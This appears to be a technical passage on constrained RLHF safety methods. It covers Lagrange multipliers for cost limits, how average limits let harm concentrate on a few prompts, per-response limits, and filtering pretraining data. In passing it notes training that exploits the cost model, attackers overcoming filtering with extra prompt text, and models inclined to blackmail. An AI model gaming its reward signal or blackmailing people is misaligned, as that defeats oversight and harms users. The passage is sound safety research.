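The multiplier λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. If every harmful response costs one unit more than every safe one, T becomes (g + λ)/β. The multiplier can therefore shift the policy towards safety even if people find the harmful answers more helpful and g is negative.

To find λ, the method samples responses from the reference for a small set of prompts and minimizes

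β · (average of log Z(x)) + λτ,

where τ is the cost limit. The slope of this function is τ minus the optimal policy's average cost. Average cost can only stay the same or fall as λ rises, so a simple binary search finds the lowest λ that meets the limit. Chittepu and colleagues then generate several responses to each prompt and select the one with the highest r − λc, which requires no further training. In their tests, a lower λ exceeded the limit and a higher one reduced helpfulness for no good reason.

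#### Why an average limit can fail

The method uses one λ for all prompts, so the limit holds only on average. Suppose the reference does harm 1% of the time on 99% of prompts and 99.999% of the time on the rest, and the overall harm rate is limited to 1%. A reward shift of 6 nats meets this limit, but the policy still does harm 99.6% of the time on the dangerous prompts. These make up only 1% of all prompts, so the limit allows harm on almost all of them. An overall limit of 0.1% would require a shift of 13.7 nats, which would reduce the harm rate on the dangerous prompts to about 10%.

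A result of Chittepu and colleagues also implies that raising λ reduces harm slowly where harm is almost certain. As λ rises, the average cost of responses to a prompt falls at a rate equal to the variance of their cost divided by β. If harmful responses cost 1 and safe ones cost 0, the variance is 0.25 when half the responses are harmful but only 0.0002 when 99.98% are. Small increases in λ therefore reduce harm mostly on prompts where harmful and safe responses are both fairly likely.

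The problem is worse when costs can be negative, because very safe responses can then offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In its example, one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe.

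The same pattern appeared in trained models. After training with the method of *Safe RLHF*, Llama 3.2 3B had an average cost of −6.92, well below the limit of 0. Yet the cost model rated only 76.7% of its responses safe, and GPT-4 rated 45.9% safe.

#### Limits on individual responses

Peng and colleagues replace the cost with max(c, 0), so a response gets no credit for being safer than the limit requires. This raised the share of safe responses to 91.5% according to the cost model and 68.6% according to GPT-4. Average helpfulness also rose slightly above the original model's, whereas training with a limit on the average cost had lowered it. Because the cost model also supplied the training signal, the gap between the two safety figures suggests that some of the improvement came from exploiting that model.

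Peng and colleagues aim to make every response safe, but their method doesn't guarantee this. They raise λ while violations continue but cap it to keep training stable. With any finite λ, a large enough L(x) can still outweigh the shift. An infinite λ would turn the optimum into the reference conditioned on safety and tilted by the helpfulness reward.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) requires the policy to be no more likely than a reference policy to exceed any given cost level. This protects better against rare but severe harm than limiting the average cost does, and the resulting models were less harmful on unfamiliar test prompts. But the standard is relative to the reference, so if someone applied it to a single prompt where the reference does harm 99.9% of the time, a policy with the same rate would pass.

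A multiplier for each prompt would solve the problem of averages directly. Reducing harm at x to a rate h takes

λ(x) = β{L(x) + ln[(1 − h)/h]} − g.

With β = 0.1, a gap of one point and a target of 1%, the required penalty on harmful responses is 0.15 points for the 99.9% prompt and 0.61 for the 99.999% prompt. These penalties give the same shifts as the lower values of β above, but they don't magnify errors in the helpfulness reward. The developer still needs to know L(x), as with a separate β, and the cost model must recognize harmful responses to that prompt.

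### Changing what the reference has learned

Developers can also lower L before reward training by filtering harmful text out of the pretraining data. In the mixture model of Wolf and colleagues, keeping only a fraction f of the text from ill-behaved sources multiplies the weight of the ill-behaved component by about f. The log-odds of harm fall by ln(1/f), which is 4.6 nats if the filter removes 99% of that text. If each sentence of a prompt adds 5 nats, an attacker can undo this with one more sentence. Filters may also miss harmful documents in which most lines look harmless.

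Filtering can achieve more if it removes knowledge that a harmful answer requires. Suppose 99% of the ill-behaved component's attempts at some dangerous recipe would fail without this knowledge. If only working recipes count as harmful, L(x) cannot exceed −4.6 nats, no matter how strongly the prompt favors bad behavior. A prompt that contains the missing facts could still overcome this limit. The approach also suits technical dangers better than insults or deception, which require no special knowledge.

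Adding text is another way to change the prior. Kutasov and colleagues added documents and stories, which lowered the log-odds of blackmail by about 2 nats. Unlike using a safer anchor or a separate β, this didn't require anyone to label the prompts on which the model would otherwise misbehave.
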